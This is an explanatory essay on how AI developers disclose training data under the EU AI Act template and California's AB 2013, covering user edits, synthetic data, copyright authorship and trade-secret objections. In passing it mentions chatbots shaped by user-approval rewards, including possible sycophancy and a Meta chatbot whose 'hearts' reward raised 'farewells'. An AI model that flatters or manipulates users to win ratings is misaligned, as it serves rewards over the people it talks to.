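The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of this summary, which covers all stages of training, including post-training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

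The section on user data contains two yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the provider trained on users' interactions with the model, and the second is whether it trained on data from its other products. A provider that answers yes to the second must describe those products and tick the types of data involved, such as text or images. There is no separate entry for ratings or edits.

The section on synthetic data covers material that the provider created, or had others create, to train directly on another model's outputs. The provider must name any models on the market that produced this material. A final section covers other sources, including data that people labelled for the provider and human-generated data for reinforcement learning.

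A model's draft that a user has edited fits best under user data, because the company collected it through a product. It does not clearly count as synthetic data, since the model in the running example wrote its email about a late delivery to answer a user, not to supply training data, and the user then changed it. But six of the email's sentences are still the model's unaltered output, so a provider could reasonably argue that it is synthetic. The Commission's instructions do not cover texts of mixed authorship.

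The same correction could end up in a different section if someone else made it:

| Who corrects the model's draft | Most likely section |
|---|---|
| A user of the product | User data |
| A paid reviewer | Other sources |
| Another model, on the provider's behalf | Synthetic data |

The second case is common. Google's reviewers, for example, read some Gemini chats and suggest better responses, which the company uses to improve its models. The template thus sorts data mainly by how the company obtained them. The three corrected emails might be identical, and none of their entries would show that a model had written most of the text.

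Another limitation is that providers who continue training a model only have to update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change the summary's content significantly. A model retrained every five hours, as Cursor's was, could go through almost 900 rounds in that time, and its summary might not change at all if the kinds of data stayed the same.

### How OpenAI and Google completed it

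In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answers no when asked whether it trained on interactions with "the AI model", but yes for its other products, naming ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI probably took "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra alone, since every ChatGPT conversation is also an interaction with a model. It published the summary the day before GPT-6 Astra's release, when the public had not yet used the model.

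On that reading, both answers can be true. But OpenAI also states that the summary applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so the first answer would be wrong for any later release trained on conversations with the original GPT-6 Astra. A reader who stopped at the first question would also miss the feedback loop, because the conversations that carry one model's habits into the next appear only under "other services or products".

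In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Google reports that it trains on user data, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps". This single summary covers Gemini 3 Pro and at least seven related models. Google also reports that it used the Gemini 3 family to generate synthetic data, so some of these models probably learned from others in the family, but the summary does not specify which learned from which.

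These documents are an improvement on what was available in December 2025, when Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief descriptions that did not resemble the template. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since found 80 summaries, but it also lists 46 other models that appear to need one and have none. The lab gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

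The detailed scores in AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* depend on what the template requires. OpenAI's entry on user data scored 74 out of 100 for transparency and 50 for usefulness, while its entries on synthetic and other data scored 93 and 71. A provider can score well on synthetic data by naming the models it used, because the template does not require it to give amounts.

### California's disclosure law

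Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish documentation of their training data, and to do so again before releasing each new system or substantial modification. The legislature has since amended the section, but the text published by AGORA still calls for only a "high-level summary" of the data. The law lists 12 categories of information, including the sources of the datasets, whether they contain personal information and whether the developer used synthetic data.

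California's AB 2013 has no separate category for user data. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the law defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. A chatbot's draft that a customer then corrected does not clearly meet this definition. A developer could comply by mentioning such drafts in a general list of sources.

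OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" as one source of training data. This phrase groups ordinary users with paid trainers, although the two judge replies under very different conditions. Because the same text covers every system, readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI changed its use of feedback between one model and the next.

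Anthropic's document is more structured but no more specific. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, notes that neither company identifies any of the datasets it used.

### Why copyright law does not supply a label

US copyright law requires a distinction between human and machine contributions to the same work, because only material by a human author qualifies for protection. The US Copyright Office's 2023 registration guidance therefore tells applicants to disclose any machine-generated material that is more than trivial and to exclude it from their claim. That year the Office registered the text of a comic book and the author's arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which Midjourney had generated.

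In a January 2025 report, the Office added that prompts alone generally do not give a person enough control to be the author of what a model produces. Creative changes to the output can qualify as authorship, which the Office decides case by case.

Under this test, the user might have no claim to the paragraph about the late delivery, even though its substance was mostly theirs. The user decided to offer free shipping, but copyright does not protect ideas, and a chatbot supplied the wording. The user also corrected the date and explained that a storm had closed the port, but copyright does not protect facts either. Contracts can lead to the opposite result. GitHub tells its users that their inputs and outputs are "yours", which settles ownership between the user and GitHub regardless of who wrote them.

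Each answer suits its own legal purpose. But a developer training on edits needs to trace each fact, and supplying a fact does not count as authorship under the copyright test. Applicants may also leave out trivial machine contributions, which might include the chatbot's short promise of a tracking link. That promise could matter a great deal to the client if no link exists. The test also depends on individual judgement, so a company could not apply it to millions of logged emails that nobody will ever register.

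### Why developers disclose little

Users' conversations can include health problems or confidential work, so privacy is a good reason not to publish them. A company could still report figures such as the share of its training examples that came from edits, without exposing anyone. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template does not require any personal information.

Privacy conflicts with keeping a detailed internal record. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and it deletes most chats after 18 months by default. Both measures protect users, but they make it harder to discover later that one person supplied hundreds of malicious ratings, or that a model wrote a supposedly human text. A company could reduce this conflict by keeping a short note of each example's origin after deleting the text.

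The second reason is trade secrets, since the exact mix of training data can be valuable to competitors. The Commission accepted this argument when it decided not to require disclosure of the mix. xAI went further and sued over California's law in December 2025, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Open Future (2024) argued against the trade secret objection, saying that information about training data allows outsiders to audit models and that the AI Act recognises the interests of the people affected.

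That reply is a reason for outsiders to want the information, but not a reason to think releasing it would be harmless to the company. The companies' own publications are better evidence about the harm. Han and colleagues published the weights Meta had placed on predicted hearts and the resulting rise in farewells. OpenAI has described the rewards behind two of its failures. Both companies have voluntarily revealed more about their use of feedback than the European template would require, although they chose what to reveal and when.

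The third reason is the work involved. The Commission allows providers of older models to leave gaps if recovering the information would be disproportionately difficult. Some small developers have still produced very good summaries, and the French company Pleias received an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. But Maynard found in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the open and European developers in an early comparison reported no training on user data. Their records are simpler to keep than those of a company with hundreds of millions of users. Such a company would need much less work to record the origin of each text when it enters the log than to reconstruct it years later.

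### What an outsider can learn about one model

A researcher could not learn from the European summary whether user feedback made GPT-6 Astra more sycophantic. In it, OpenAI states that it "may use" conversations from ChatGPT and Codex to train its models, including this one. The summary does not mention ratings or show whether OpenAI used any of the conversations as rewards, examples to imitate or edit pairs. Maynard points out that nobody audits these summaries, so even a definite answer would be the company's own assertion.

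Knowing the amount of user data would not be enough to judge its effect on a model. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million replies. If each reply were 300 tokens long, they would total 300 million tokens, or 0.003% of a training set of ten trillion. Yet the reward model changed how Meta's chatbot spoke to people. The two versions trained on hearts could also have identical European summaries, although one put three times as much weight on hearts as the other. The researcher would therefore need to know the weight of the reward as well as the source of the data.

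The entry on synthetic data is more useful. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that wrote training material for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 was known to mention goblins often. GPT-6 Astra might have inherited this tendency, and a researcher can check by counting the goblins in its replies. If there are few, either OpenAI's filters worked or GPT-5.5 contributed too little text to have an effect. Only OpenAI can search the training data to find out which.
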